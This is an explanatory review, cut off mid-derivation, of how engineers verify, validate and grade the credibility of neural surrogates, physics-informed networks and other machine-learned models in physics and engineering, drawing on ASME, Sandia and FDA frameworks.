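# Oversight of AI models used as instruments in physical science and engineering

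## Neural models in the physical sciences and the tests simulations already face

Scientific machine learning (SciML) is the use of machine learning to replace, speed up or correct computer models of physical systems. Neural networks now stand in for airflow and climate simulations, represent the quantum states of materials and help researchers choose their next experiment. For decades, engineers have had rules for deciding when to believe a computer simulation, but they wrote those rules for programs that solve equations from physics. A neural network computes its output from a very large set of fitted numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how it reaches that output. Overseeing such models therefore means finding out which of the old checks still work and what can replace those that don't.

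Car designers want to know the drag of every candidate shape because drag strongly affects fuel consumption and electric range. They usually calculate it with a computational fluid dynamics (CFD) program, which solves the equations of air flow around the body and adds up pressure and friction over its surface. *PMRT* (Jacob, Mrosek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Volkswagen and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, puts the average run at 20 hours on 1,000 processor cores, with some runs taking days. A neural surrogate, a network fitted to the results of earlier runs, predicts the pressure over the whole body in milliseconds to seconds. An engineer can use it to try hundreds of shapes in an afternoon, but has to decide whether to trust its predictions.

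How far engineers should trust a neural surrogate depends heavily on the car. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested five surrogates trained on 436 simulations of a single car family, a notchback saloon varied through 16 shape parameters. On designs from that family outside the training set, the two best networks had pressure errors of about 4%. Without retraining, the same two networks had errors of 73% to 127% on four other collections of simulations: production-style road cars, sport utility vehicles and two kinds of simplified test body. A network that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have had an error of 100%. The collections also differ in solver, turbulence model, scale or wind speed, so shape alone does not explain the larger errors, but an engineer starting a new project may well face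 several of these changes at once.

Retraining on a few runs of the new class reduces the error on that class but can raise it on the original one. After ten simulations of the production-style cars, one network's error on them fell from 102% to about 20%, while its error on the original family rose from 4% to 35%. Mixing old simulations into the retraining held the error on the original family to about 10%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the range of conditions it was measured on. Jacob and colleagues judged in 2025 that the available data could not yet support a model that works for any car shape, so they propose using the surrogate to narrow the field, CFD to check the promising designs, and wind-tunnel tests to check the CFD several times during a car's development. It is harder to decide whether to trust a model when a slower, better-tested check is missing or too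 expensive, as with predictions of a glacier's state in 2100.

### What each kind of model learns from

The car network is a surrogate that imitates a simulator (other surrogates imitate an experiment), so it is trained on the simulator's inputs and outputs. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, see the main use of such models in procedures that run one model many times, such as design optimisation or uncertainty estimation. In particle physics, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) report in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that simulating a detector's response takes 1 to 10 seconds per collision and that a full analysis may need one to ten billion collisions, or at least thirty years on one processor. Networks that imitate the detector simulation can run a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. Surrogates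 also inherit the flaws of the simulator they imitate. The drag errors of Jacob and colleagues' networks levelled off at 2.4 thousandths of the drag coefficient. The team suspects that part of this remaining error comes from noise in the training simulations, some of which settle only to within 1.5 thousandths.

A neural operator is a surrogate that maps a whole input field to a whole solution field. For heat flow in a plate, the input could be the conductivity at every point and the output the temperature at every point. The usual method, described in *NOWS* (2025), is to draw an input field at random from a chosen distribution, solve the equation for it with a conventional program, and fit the network to many such pairs of inputs and solutions. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* that most of the computing happens before first use, and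 each later query takes little. However, the network depends on the distribution chosen at the start. New geometries, grids or boundary conditions can produce large errors without warning.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) needs no solved examples. It represents the solution of one particular problem, taking a position and a time and returning, say, a temperature, and training pushes it towards satisfying the governing equation. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is a weighted sum:

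L = λ₁ L(equation) + λ₂ L(boundary) + λ₃ L(start) + λ₄ L(data)

The first term in a PINN's loss measures how badly the network's output violates the equation at a set of sampled points. The next two do the same for the boundary and starting conditions, and an optional last term measures the mismatch with observations. PINNs appeal to researchers who have few measurements, or who want to infer an unknown material property along with the solution. However, a new problem usually requires a new training run, and a low loss does not guarantee a correct solution. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, examined simple equations on which PINNs are known to fail, and found that the networks satisfied the equation at the sampled points but not elsewhere.

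Other networks do only part of a simulator's job. A flow program cannot resolve the smallest eddies on a grid of practical size, so it needs a formula for their effect on the larger flow, and a network trained on finer simulations or on experiments can supply one. A network can also supply the first guess for an iterative solver, as in *NOWS*. Errors in that guess matter less because the solver keeps refining it until it meets the solver's own tolerance, so a bad guess mostly wastes time.

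Some models learn directly from measurements. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, an account of work at the US national laboratory Sandia, recommends machine-learned models where conventional simulation is unrealistic or inadequate, and describes prototypes built from test and experimental data. Other models analyse measurements but are trained on simulations. Grosso and colleagues note that many of the networks that sort collider data learn from simulated collisions, which physicists can label because they know what happened in each one. Any error in the simulation then passes into the analysis of the real data.

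Neural quantum states are usually trained without a data set. Describing a quantum system of N two-state particles takes 2ᴺ numbers, which at N = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A neural quantum state is a network that computes any one of these numbers on demand, using far fewer parameters. Its main use is finding the lowest-energy states of many-particle systems. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* (2026) explains that physicists cannot train the network on examples because the true state is what they are trying to find. Instead, they adjust the network to lower the energy of the state it represents, which can never fall below the true minimum.

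### Four checks and a bookshelf

Engineers sort the evidence for a simulation under four names: verification, calibration, validation and uncertainty quantification. A bookshelf is enough to explain them.

Suppose a furniture maker wants to know how far a shelf will sag. The shelf is a plank 1 metre long, 20 centimetres wide and 2 centimetres thick, supported at its ends, with a 30-kilogram load at its middle. The standard beam formula gives the sag as FL³/(48EI), where F is the weight of the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the wood and I a number that depends on the cross-section. For wood with a stiffness of 10 gigapascals, the sag is 4.6 millimetres. The maker also has a program that divides the plank into small elements and solves the underlying equations numerically, so it can handle notches and odd brackets for which no formula exists.

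Verification is checking that the program solves the intended equations correctly and accurately enough. In code verification, the program should return 4.6 millimetres for the plain plank, and its error should shrink at the rate theory predicts as the elements get smaller. The notched plank has no formula, so the maker uses solution verification, repeatedly halving the element size and estimating the remaining error from how much the answer still changes.

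The next step is calibration. Wood varies, so the maker loads one plank, measures the sag and adjusts E until the program's prediction matches the measurement. Validation then checks the calibrated program against measurements not used in calibration, such as those from other planks under other loads, with a tolerance that suits the purpose. A program can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, wood creeps under a load over months, so an equation that omits creep predicts too little sag, even if the program solves it exactly. The range of planks and loads in these tests is called the validation domain, and a shelf twice as long as the tested planks lies outside it.

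Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means estimating how far a prediction may be wrong and what the sources of error are. If stiffness varies by 20% either way between planks, the predicted sag ranges from 3.8 to 5.7 millimetres. That range doesn't include errors in the load, the measurement or the program.

Engineering societies wrote rules for testing simulations because people often build them for situations where they cannot or will not run the experiment. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide for fluid dynamics in 1998, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published one for solid mechanics in 2006. In 2022, ASME published a common vocabulary, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation*. A new edition is due in 2027. Sandia National Laboratories has its own process for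 assessing the credibility of simulations.

### From equations first to data first

The shelf program starts from a law of mechanics and uses measurements later, to set a stiffness and to check a result. Jakeman and colleagues call this approach deductive. The modeller derives equations from conservation laws and material properties and works out what follows. Machine learning is inductive, meaning that it extracts relationships from examples, and these relationships need not be causal. Jakeman and colleagues use the example of the Humboldt Glacier, one of the largest in Greenland and a likely contributor to sea-level rise this century.

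A conventional ice-sheet model couples two equations. The first tracks the thickness of the ice, which changes as ice flows in or out, snow falls and ice melts. The second gives the velocity of the ice from its thickness and the friction at its bed, and it takes most of the computing time because it has to be solved again at every time step. He, Perego and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling*, kept the thickness equation and replaced the velocity solver with a neural operator. To train it, they ran the conventional model for 100 simulated years under each of 280 randomly drawn friction maps and fitted the network to the resulting velocities. They did not build any law of ice flow directly into the network, so whatever it reproduces of that law comes from those runs.

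On eight friction maps outside the training set, the hybrid's ice thickness stayed within 3% of the conventional model's over those 100 years. From year 100 to year 150, beyond the span of the training data, the gap grew roughly linearly. The change in ice mass, which is what matters for sea level, differed by about 10% at most. A complete hybrid run took 24 seconds, compared with 123 for the conventional model, a useful saving when estimating the spread of outcomes over thousands of friction maps. One training scheme seemed to make the hybrid slightly underestimate the mass loss, and the team had not worked out why.

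These comparisons all test the hybrid against the simulator it imitates, not against the glacier, so they bear on verification but don't show whether the ice model itself is right. Jakeman and colleagues want further steps before anyone makes a claim about the real Humboldt, and these are much the same for both kinds of model. Nobody can measure friction at the bed directly, so the modeller calibrates the model by adjusting the friction map until the computed surface velocities match the observed ones. Calibration differs from training in that it adjusts a physical input and leaves the network's trained weights unchanged. Validation then needs separate observations, such as how fast the glacier's grounding line (where the ice lifts off its bed and starts to float) has moved in the last decade. Neither set of observations covers the prediction that people care about, which is the mass lost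 by 2100.

In an equation-based model, a wrong assumption usually sits in an equation or a parameter, where a reviewer can find and challenge it, but in a learned model it may sit in the choice of training runs. He and colleagues generated their training runs under a single low-emission climate scenario, so a high-emission future could fall outside the conditions the network was trained on, even though the laws of ice flow would be the same. This is why the adapted credibility process in Sandia News starts with whether the data represent the relevant population, before turning to code or predictions. The contrast is not absolute, because PINNs and neural quantum states can train on an equation or an energy with no data, and conventional simulators contain many fitted formulas.

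### Opacity, interpretability and explainability

A reviewer who suspects that a network contains a wrong assumption also has trouble finding it by inspecting the network. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes two ideas that physicists often conflate. Interpretability is about a model's structure, or how well a person can understand, or at least approximate, its inner workings and how it reaches its output. Explainability is about its scientific content, or how well a person can match that understanding to existing knowledge of the subject. A model can be opaque, meaning it lacks interpretability, because a company keeps it secret or because it has too many weights to follow, even when all of them are open to view. The second is the usual situation with deep networks in physics.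 The paper compares it to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output people could work out from the code in principle but not in practice.

Newton's law of gravity is both interpretable and explainable. Its form alone shows that forces grow in proportion to the gravitational constant and that the formula becomes unsafe to use as the distance approaches zero. The formulas that cosmologists use for the density of dark-matter halos are interpretable but not fully explainable, because the effect of each parameter is clear but nobody can say why halos have that particular profile. Almost no models are explainable without being interpretable, since connecting part of a model to physics requires identifying that part first. For surrogates, Gambhir and colleagues ask for little interpretability but a good deal of explainability, much of which comes from the simulator that the surrogate approximates.

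Large simulators, like neural models, are partly opaque. Collider simulations, for example, include a step that turns quarks into observable particles, using parameters that nobody can derive from first principles. Even when a cosmological simulation is based on Newtonian gravity throughout, the people who run it can struggle to explain the shapes of the galaxies it produces. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size.

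The axiom is a useful corrective, but it overlooks an important difference in how simulators and neural networks can be checked. A reviewer can take a simulator's routine for one physical process, run it alone on a problem with a known answer, and compare its error with the rate that theory predicts. A single weight in a network has no comparable physical meaning, and, as Jakeman and colleagues point out, neural networks generally have no known convergence rate outside special classes of problem. Simulators are hard to understand mostly because of the behaviour that emerges when well-understood components interact, whereas in a network even the individual components are not well understood.

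### The same words in particle physics

Particle physicists use some of these terms differently from ASME, so readers of both literatures can misread a claim. Grosso and colleagues use "verification" to mean systematic checks, after training, of whether a model satisfies the assumptions of its scientific task and in which regimes physicists can rely on it. They favour checking after training because building statistical guarantees into networks with billions of parameters has become impractical. Under ASME's definitions, much of this checking is validation and some is UQ.

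"Validation" also has two meanings. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), the opening article of a series on statistical standards for machine learning in physics, defines it in its glossary as assessing performance on data kept out of training, which is the common usage in machine learning. Jakeman and colleagues reserve the word for comparison with independent observations of the real system, judged against a stated purpose. The 4% error of the car surrogates is a validation result only in the first sense. Nerrise and colleagues measured it on the 48 designs in the data set's official "validation split", all of which are simulations, and used no wind-tunnel measurements.

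## How standards match the evidence to the stakes

A 4% pressure error may be small enough for deciding which car shapes to simulate next, but not for approving a car whose only drag figure comes from the network. Engineers therefore grade credibility, requiring more evidence the more a decision depends on a model and the worse a mistake would be. Sandia developed one scheme for doing this and has used it mainly for nuclear weapons simulations, while ASME wrote another for medical devices. People who want to apply either scheme to neural networks have had to decide which parts to keep.

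### Scoring what a team has done

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed a one-page table for judging how thoroughly a team has checked a simulation for a particular engineering use. They had heard colleagues defend a simulation because its physics was more detailed than a rival's, or because an excellent scientist had built it. They thought neither was enough when the subject was a reactor or a nuclear waste store. Their table has six rows, which they call elements:

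- representation and geometric fidelity, or how much of the real object's shape and detail the model leaves out
- physics and material model fidelity, or how far the model rests on physical law rather than on fitting
- code verification
- solution verification
- model validation
- uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis, which includes finding the inputs that affect the output most

An assessor gives each element a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the team relies on judgement and experience. Level 1 means some informal assessment and internal review, and level 2 means some formal assessment and external review. At level 3, the team has formally assessed everything, and independent outsiders have reviewed essentially all of it.

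The uncertainty row depends on the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is natural variation that further study cannot remove, such as differences in stiffness between planks. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, such as not knowing how fast the wood creeps, which a longer experiment would reduce.

| Level | Typical use | What the team has done about uncertainty |
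|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scoping study, where little depends on the simulation | Used judgement only, calculated single answers, and left uncertainty and sensitivity aside |
| 1 | Design support, with moderate consequences | Carried both kinds of uncertainty through to the output without separating them, tried out sensitivities informally, and made many strong assumptions |
| 2 | Support for qualification (showing that a part meets its requirements), with high consequences | Separated the two kinds and identified each in the output, measured sensitivity to most parameters, estimated the numerical error of the uncertainty calculation, kept some strong assumptions, and had some peer review |
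| 3 | Qualification or certification that rests on the simulation, with high consequences | Treated both kinds comprehensively, measured sensitivity to parameters and to the choice of model, shown that the numerical error is small, made no significant assumptions, and had independent peer review |

To reach a level, a team must also meet the requirements of the levels below it. An assessor gives six scores, which can include part marks such as 1.5. In an example from Oberkampf and colleagues, a simulation scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. The team then runs it many times with different weld strengths and finds that this variation has a large effect. This analysis raises the last score from 0 to 1. The person making the decision now knows about an uncertainty that nobody had estimated, although the predictions are no more accurate.

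Oberkampf and colleagues found that users of the table commonly took a rising score to mean that the predictions had improved, when the scores only describe the checking. They also advised against combining the six scores into one. If managers insist on a summary, Oberkampf and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum and maximum along with the average, since an average can hide a zero. The scores are also partly matters of opinion. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, describe the model as a tool for drawing out expert judgement.

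### Deciding how much is enough

The maturity model is mostly for recording what a team has done, while ASME VVUQ 40 (2018) is mostly for deciding beforehand how much the team needs to do. Engineers start with the question of interest, which states the decision they face as a question. They then write down the context of use: what the model will predict, under which conditions, and what other evidence will bear on the decision.

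The team next assesses model risk. This depends on the model's influence, meaning how much the decision relies on it compared with other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. ASME's rule, as given in its March 2026 portfolio brochure, is that credibility should be in proportion to both. The team therefore sets a credibility goal for each kind of evidence, such as how thoroughly to verify the code or how closely the test conditions should match those of use. It then gathers the evidence and judges whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the team can improve the model, collect more evidence or give the model a smaller role.

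ASME's worked example, VVUQ 40.1, concerns the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shinbone. Trays come in several sizes. A computer model of the physical fatigue test picks the size most likely to fail, and that size then goes on the test rig. The physical test still decides whether the chosen tray is strong enough, which limits the model's influence. However, if the model picks the wrong size, a weaker tray could reach patients untested.

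The standard relies on sound engineering judgement and is neither a step-by-step guide nor a quantitative method, according to the scope statement reproduced by GlobalSpec, a seller of technical standards. The subcommittee that wrote it considers it general enough for fields other than medical devices. A weakness of any such scheme is that the people who want to use the model often also rate the model's influence and the consequences of error, and a low rating means less work for them.

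### One surrogate, two decisions

An aerofoil surrogate shows how the same evidence can be enough for one decision but not for another. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, trained a small network to predict the lift and drag of a standard wing section, the NACA 0012. Its inputs are the angle at which the air meets the wing and the Reynolds number, which combines speed, size and viscosity. The training data came from flow simulations at angles from −10° to 10° and three Reynolds numbers between 2 million and 9 million. The team compared the results with wind-tunnel measurements.

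Suppose the designer of a light aircraft wants to use this section for the tail. Early on, the designer uses the network to choose which flight conditions to simulate in full. The network's influence is modest because a simulation will follow, and a mistake wastes a few days of computing. Later, the designer gives the certifying authority the network's figure as the only evidence that the tail produces enough lift at landing speed. The network now has all the influence, and a mistake could cause a crash.

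An assessor who read the 2007 descriptions literally might give the network roughly these scores for use on the tail.

| Element | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | A two-dimensional section, without the tail's tips, hinge gaps or moving elevator | 1 |
| Physics and material models | The network is a statistical fit, although the simulation behind it solves flow equations | 0 |
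| Code verification | The simulation follows a published NASA test case, but the network has no known convergence rate to check | 0.5 |
| Solution verification | Successively finer grids give an error estimate for the simulated lift and drag | 1 |
| Validation | Wind-tunnel lift and drag from −4° to 10°, with measurement error inferred from a brief remark about repeatability | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty | Estimates for grid error, measurement error and the network's own variation, but none for uncertain inputs | 1 |

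For early scoping, level 0 is enough in every row, so the designer can go ahead. For certification, the target is level 3, and every row falls short. More work could raise most of the scores. For instance, the team could add input uncertainty to its calculation, which already extends the one in ASME VVUQ 20 with a term for the surrogate. No amount of training data would raise a pure network's score in the physics row, however, because the 2007 table places fully empirical models at level 0 and requires every model to be physics-based at level 3.

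VVUQ 40 offers the designer a way round this. The consequence of a weak tail is more or less fixed, but the designer can reduce the network's influence. If the designer tests the tail in a wind tunnel and uses the network only to choose the test conditions, most of the burden of proof moves to the test. However, nothing in the software stops a team from later using the same network for certification. If the context of use is written down, a reviewer can at least compare it with what the team is actually doing.

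### Changing the elements for machine learning

Sandia addressed the problem of the physics row by changing the rows of the maturity model. Acquesta (2024) presented a version for machine learning in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*. Geometric fidelity becomes data representation, because a learned model can be no more credible than its data. Physics fidelity becomes domain awareness, which is broader because people also use machine learning where the knowledge worth preserving is not physics. The two verification rows merge into code and solution evaluation, while validation and uncertainty quantification stay. The new version adds explainability because machine-learning researchers have made it a priority for building trust. Acquesta also says that someone needs to evaluate how mature the explanation methods are.

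Acquesta judges that validation and uncertainty quantification transfer readily to learned models, because both concern a model's output. An engineer can compare a predicted lift with a measured one regardless of how the prediction was made. Verification transfers poorly because most learned models have no equations to start from, and Acquesta calls code and solution evaluation one of the hardest elements to define. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the proof only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

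Acquesta's main example is a model of an epidemic. The usual equations describe how people move between groups such as the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, but leave out things like quarantine. Researchers can put a small neural network inside the equations and train it on case counts to supply the missing effect. This can reduce the error from using the wrong equations, but it adds uncertainty about the network's weights, architecture and training, which the modeller has to combine with the existing uncertainty.

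"Readily" may be too strong a word even for the two elements that stayed, because engineers can ask the old questions about a network but don't always have a method for answering them. Acquesta lists as an open problem how splitting data into training, validation and test sets, as is usual in machine learning, relates to the engineer's sequence of calibration and validation. Jakeman and colleagues write that engineers have made some progress in estimating extrapolation error for models that combine trusted equations with a less reliable part, but that doing so for purely learned models still needs a lot of research.

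Work on the data element goes back at least to 2021, when Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* described a project to classify electrical signals from non-destructive tests of nuclear stockpile parts. The team wanted to separate noise that no further measurement would remove from uncertainty that more data or a better model could reduce, so that it could spend its testing budget on the reducible uncertainty.

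Acquesta also distinguishes three terms that people tend to confuse. Credibility is the technical evidence for a model, trustworthiness is a property of the model, and trust is the decision-maker's state of mind. A decision-maker can trust a model without credible evidence for it, so the fact that engineers already rely on a surrogate doesn't show that it is good.

### A standard still in committee

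ASME has had a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, for several years, but it has not yet produced a standard. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page lists it as one of nine subcommittees. The March 2026 brochure describes eleven published documents, none of them from VVUQ 70. The programme for ASME's May 2026 symposium (ASME, 2026) includes a three-hour meeting of the subcommittee and two sessions on machine-learning models. It also includes a talk on the release of a new guide for manufacturing models, but no talk on the release of a guide for machine learning. The closest document in the brochure is VVUQ 60.1, a guideline on choosing simulation software, whether the software is based on theory or on empirical data. A company buying a neural surrogate could use it to question the seller.

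The subcommittee's chair is Joshua Kaizer, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who has reviewed more than thirty reactor models and simulations. His *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (2025) reports that VVUQ 70 is now focusing on a credibility framework for machine learning, and proposes one for models that predict physical values. Most existing frameworks grew out of experience, so they may miss errors that nobody has seen before. Kaizer instead starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and works out what follows from them. An assessor then judges whether the evidence reasonably shows that each axiom is true of the model.

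Kaizer also assumes that any framework good enough for learned models must work for physics-based ones too. In this view, a physics-based model is a special case of a data-driven model, in which the modeller knows more than the current data show.

Suppose the maker of the bookshelf has measured only planks 1 metre long. A network fitted to those measurements has no information about how length affects sag, because length never varied. In the beam formula, sag grows with the cube of the length, so the maker can predict that a 2-metre shelf will sag eight times as much, or about 37 millimetres. It is sensible to ask whether the evidence covers the intended use for both models, but with the formula the maker can answer partly from mechanics, which is the extra knowledge Kaizer has in mind.

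The idea works less well for numerical error. A program that divides the plank into too few elements usually makes the simulated plank too stiff. The maker can hide this error during calibration by choosing a stiffness value that is too low, so that the program matches every plank tested. The program may still be wrong for a notched plank, where the numerical error is different. Halving the element size will reveal the mistake, which measurements on plain planks cannot do. An assessor who treated the program as one more fit to data might never run that check.

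Kaizer's *Developing a Universal Error Assessment Framework for Modeling and Simulation*, an earlier proposal, allows for this. It separates the real system, the conceptual model, the mathematical model, the computational model and the data, and defines errors in terms of these components. It requires a complete set of errors, meaning that anyone who knew every error exactly could correct the simulation to match reality. Kaizer accepts that physics-based and learned models have different sets of errors. Together, the two proposals support the reasonable position that both kinds of model have to meet the same requirements, but that engineers need different checks to show that they do.

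The 2007 table by Oberkampf and colleagues puts fully empirical models at the bottom of the physics scale. Under Kaizer's approach, however, a neural network with dense, relevant data could in principle be credible for a serious decision within the range of those data. Kaizer points out that engineers have used data-driven models for over a century. But Kaizer presented both proposals as conference talks. How well the axioms work will also depend on how much evidence assessors accept as a reasonable demonstration.

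In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that comes closer to a working procedure for AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft shares the main ideas of VVUQ 40. *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes seven steps: a company states the question, defines the context of use, assesses the model's risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, records the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft covers laboratory and clinical studies, manufacturing and monitoring after sale, but not drug discovery.

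The FDA appears not to have finalised the guidance. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation" and would be non-binding even in final form. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. A final version may be hard to find by the draft's title, because federal agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, according to a page the FDA (2026) updated in November.

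Engineers have begun to borrow from the draft anyway. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Credibility Assessment of Computational Models*, Behandish, Stinville and colleagues propose a similar process for models that help to discover metal alloys. These models use microscope measurements to predict how an alloy will withstand months of load or repeated stress, which cuts testing time from weeks or months to a few days. The risk depends on how engineers use the prediction, so the model can meet a much lower standard if the alloy goes on to full testing than if it goes into an aircraft on the strength of the prediction.

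### Guidance from researchers

In the meantime, Jakeman and colleagues offer 16 recommendations, in four groups, for people who build or publish scientific machine-learning models. They see trustworthiness as a matter of degree and cite the 2007 maturity model, but they set no levels, so readers have to decide how far to take each recommendation. They consider the validation group relevant mainly to papers that make a claim about a particular real system. The other three groups apply even to a paper that only introduces a new algorithm.

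The first group has four recommendations on defining the problem. Modellers should state the model's purpose and what they already know about the system, and specify the conditions under which they will verify, calibrate, validate and use the model. They should also choose the quantities of interest carefully and record why they chose one model structure over others. What counts as accurate depends on the purpose. A surrogate for optimising a design has to be accurate along the path the search takes, whereas one for assessing risk has to be accurate across many conditions, so an average error that is acceptable for one could make the other useless.

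The two recommendations for verification are to test the model first on simple problems with known answers and then on realistic ones. In both cases, modellers should also retrain the network on different samples and from different random starting points, and report how much the error changes.

The three validation recommendations follow the order in which modellers work. Modellers should first calibrate in terms of probability, which for the Humboldt Glacier would give a range of plausible friction maps rather than a single best one. They should then test the model against requirements that suit its purpose, and finally estimate every source of uncertainty in the prediction itself. Learned models add sampling error to the usual sources, because the training data are finite, and optimisation error, because training may not find the best weights. The people who will use a prediction have to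 decide how precise it needs to be, which depends on the stakes. Jakeman and colleagues suggest that a forecast of sea-level rise might need to be precise to 1% of its mean value, and that aerospace design may demand much more precision.

The remaining seven recommendations, which are about building credibility continuously, are to document where the data came from and how they were processed, measure sensitivity to random choices in training, report how settings such as the network's depth were chosen, test the software and make the results reproducible, compare the model with alternatives, and explain how it reaches its predictions. Even some of the routine steps can change a model's range. For example, if a simulator crashes on some inputs and the modeller drops those runs, the network is never trained on that part of the problem, and a user can't know this unless somebody wrote it down.

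Practice fell well short of this advice when Jakeman and colleagues wrote. They cite a review of more than 140 highly cited environmental papers that used machine learning. Only 19.6% of the papers used a formal method to choose the model's settings, and another 25.7% used trial and error. In 37.8%, the researchers did not compare their model with any other machine-learning method.

Like Acquesta's revised elements, the recommendations put data near the centre, keep validation and uncertainty, and add some form of explanation, which the 2007 table lacked. Jakeman also works at Sandia, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two lists came from separate institutions.

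Particle physicists and cosmologists have started a separate effort called VERaiPHY (Validation & Evaluation for Robust AI in PHYsics). It came out of PHYSTAT, a series of workshops that has brought physicists and statisticians together since 2000. The *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (2026), from a software institute for particle physics, traces VERaiPHY to two workshops in 2024. The paper compares physicists' relationship with machine learning today to their relationship with statistics two decades ago, describing them as skilled users who would gain from working more closely with specialists.

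VERaiPHY applies much the same statistical standard to every analysis and has no counterpart to model risk or maturity levels. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues write that a narrow uncertainty band is useful only if physicists can show it to be calibrated. Calibrated here means that a 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Physicists can often check this on simulated data, where they know the true value. They also want more from a model than an engineer usually wants from a surrogate. A network that reproduces collider data perfectly may have captured the effect of an unknown particle in its weights, but physicists still need to express that effect as a law with parameters they can measure.

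The series will have ten articles, most of them on a single method or problem, such as uncertainty, robustness, generative models or the search for new signals. Early-career researchers write them, sometimes with senior advisers. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler wrote the eighth, on interpretability, and Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich wrote the tenth, on AI-driven discovery. By August 2026, eight were public, and the articles on symmetries and representation learning were still in preparation.

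## Verification: does the network solve the intended problem?

Verification transfers poorly to neural networks, largely because a trained network has no mesh to refine. A mesh is the grid of cells or elements on which a simulator solves its equations. Researchers use several weaker tests instead. For networks that solve a known equation, they can sometimes also compute a guaranteed limit on the error.

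### Known answers and finer meshes

Most equations of practical interest have no solution that anyone can write down, so the code that solves them is hard to test. The method of manufactured solutions avoids this problem by starting from the answer. For example, suppose the code computes the steady temperature u along a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at zero. In suitable units, the equation is −u″ = f, where f is the heating at each point x. The engineer picks an answer, say u = sin(πx), and differentiates it twice to find the heating that would produce it, π² sin(πx). Given that heating, the program should return sin(πx). The chosen answer doesn't have to be realistic, because the test only checks whether the code solves the equation correctly.

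The engineer then repeats the test on finer meshes. If halving the element size should in theory quarter the error but only halves it, the code probably has a bug or the mesh is still too coarse for the theory to apply. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) describes this kind of check on a collection of solver programs meant for training a language model. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a steepening wave, the manufactured solution is a sine wave moving at constant speed.

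Solution verification, for problems with no known answer, uses the differences between successive meshes. Call the results f₃, f₂ and f₁, from the coarsest mesh to the finest, and let r be the factor by which the element size shrinks each time. If the error is proportional to some power p of the element size, then

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

Engineers call p the observed order of accuracy. Suppose a flow program gives the pressure drop in a pipe bend as 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01 kilopascals, with r = 2. The differences are 0.12 and 0.03, their ratio is 4, and p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. A formula called Richardson extrapolation then estimates the result on an infinitely fine mesh:

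f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 1.01 − 0.03/3 = 1.00

The result on the finest mesh is therefore about 1% too high. If the program's method also has a theoretical order of 2, the engineer has good reason to trust this estimate. If p comes out much lower, the extrapolation is unsafe, and the flow may contain a shock or another sharp feature that the mesh does not capture well.

### Where a network's error comes from

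Enlarging a network, giving it more training data or training it for longer may not make its answer more accurate. Suppose three networks, each twice as wide as the last, give the pressure drop as 1.16, 1.04 and 1.05. The ratio in the formula is then negative, so p is undefined. Retraining the widest network from a different random start might give 1.02 instead, which would make p 2.6. Because p can change this much with the random start, it can't be used to extrapolate.

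Network errors also tend to level off. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) reports that the error of four surrogates fell quickly as the training set grew, but more slowly beyond about 20,000 examples, probably because the networks had become too small for the data. A wider or deeper network might restart the improvement, but Jakeman and colleagues point out that no general procedure exists for deciding how to enlarge a network as the data increase.

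It helps to split the error into three parts. Let u be the true solution and û the trained network's answer. Let u₁ be the best answer that any choice of weights could give, and u₂ the answer from the weights that best fit the available data. Then

‖u − û‖ ≤ ‖u − u₁‖ + ‖u₁ − u₂‖ + ‖u₂ − û‖

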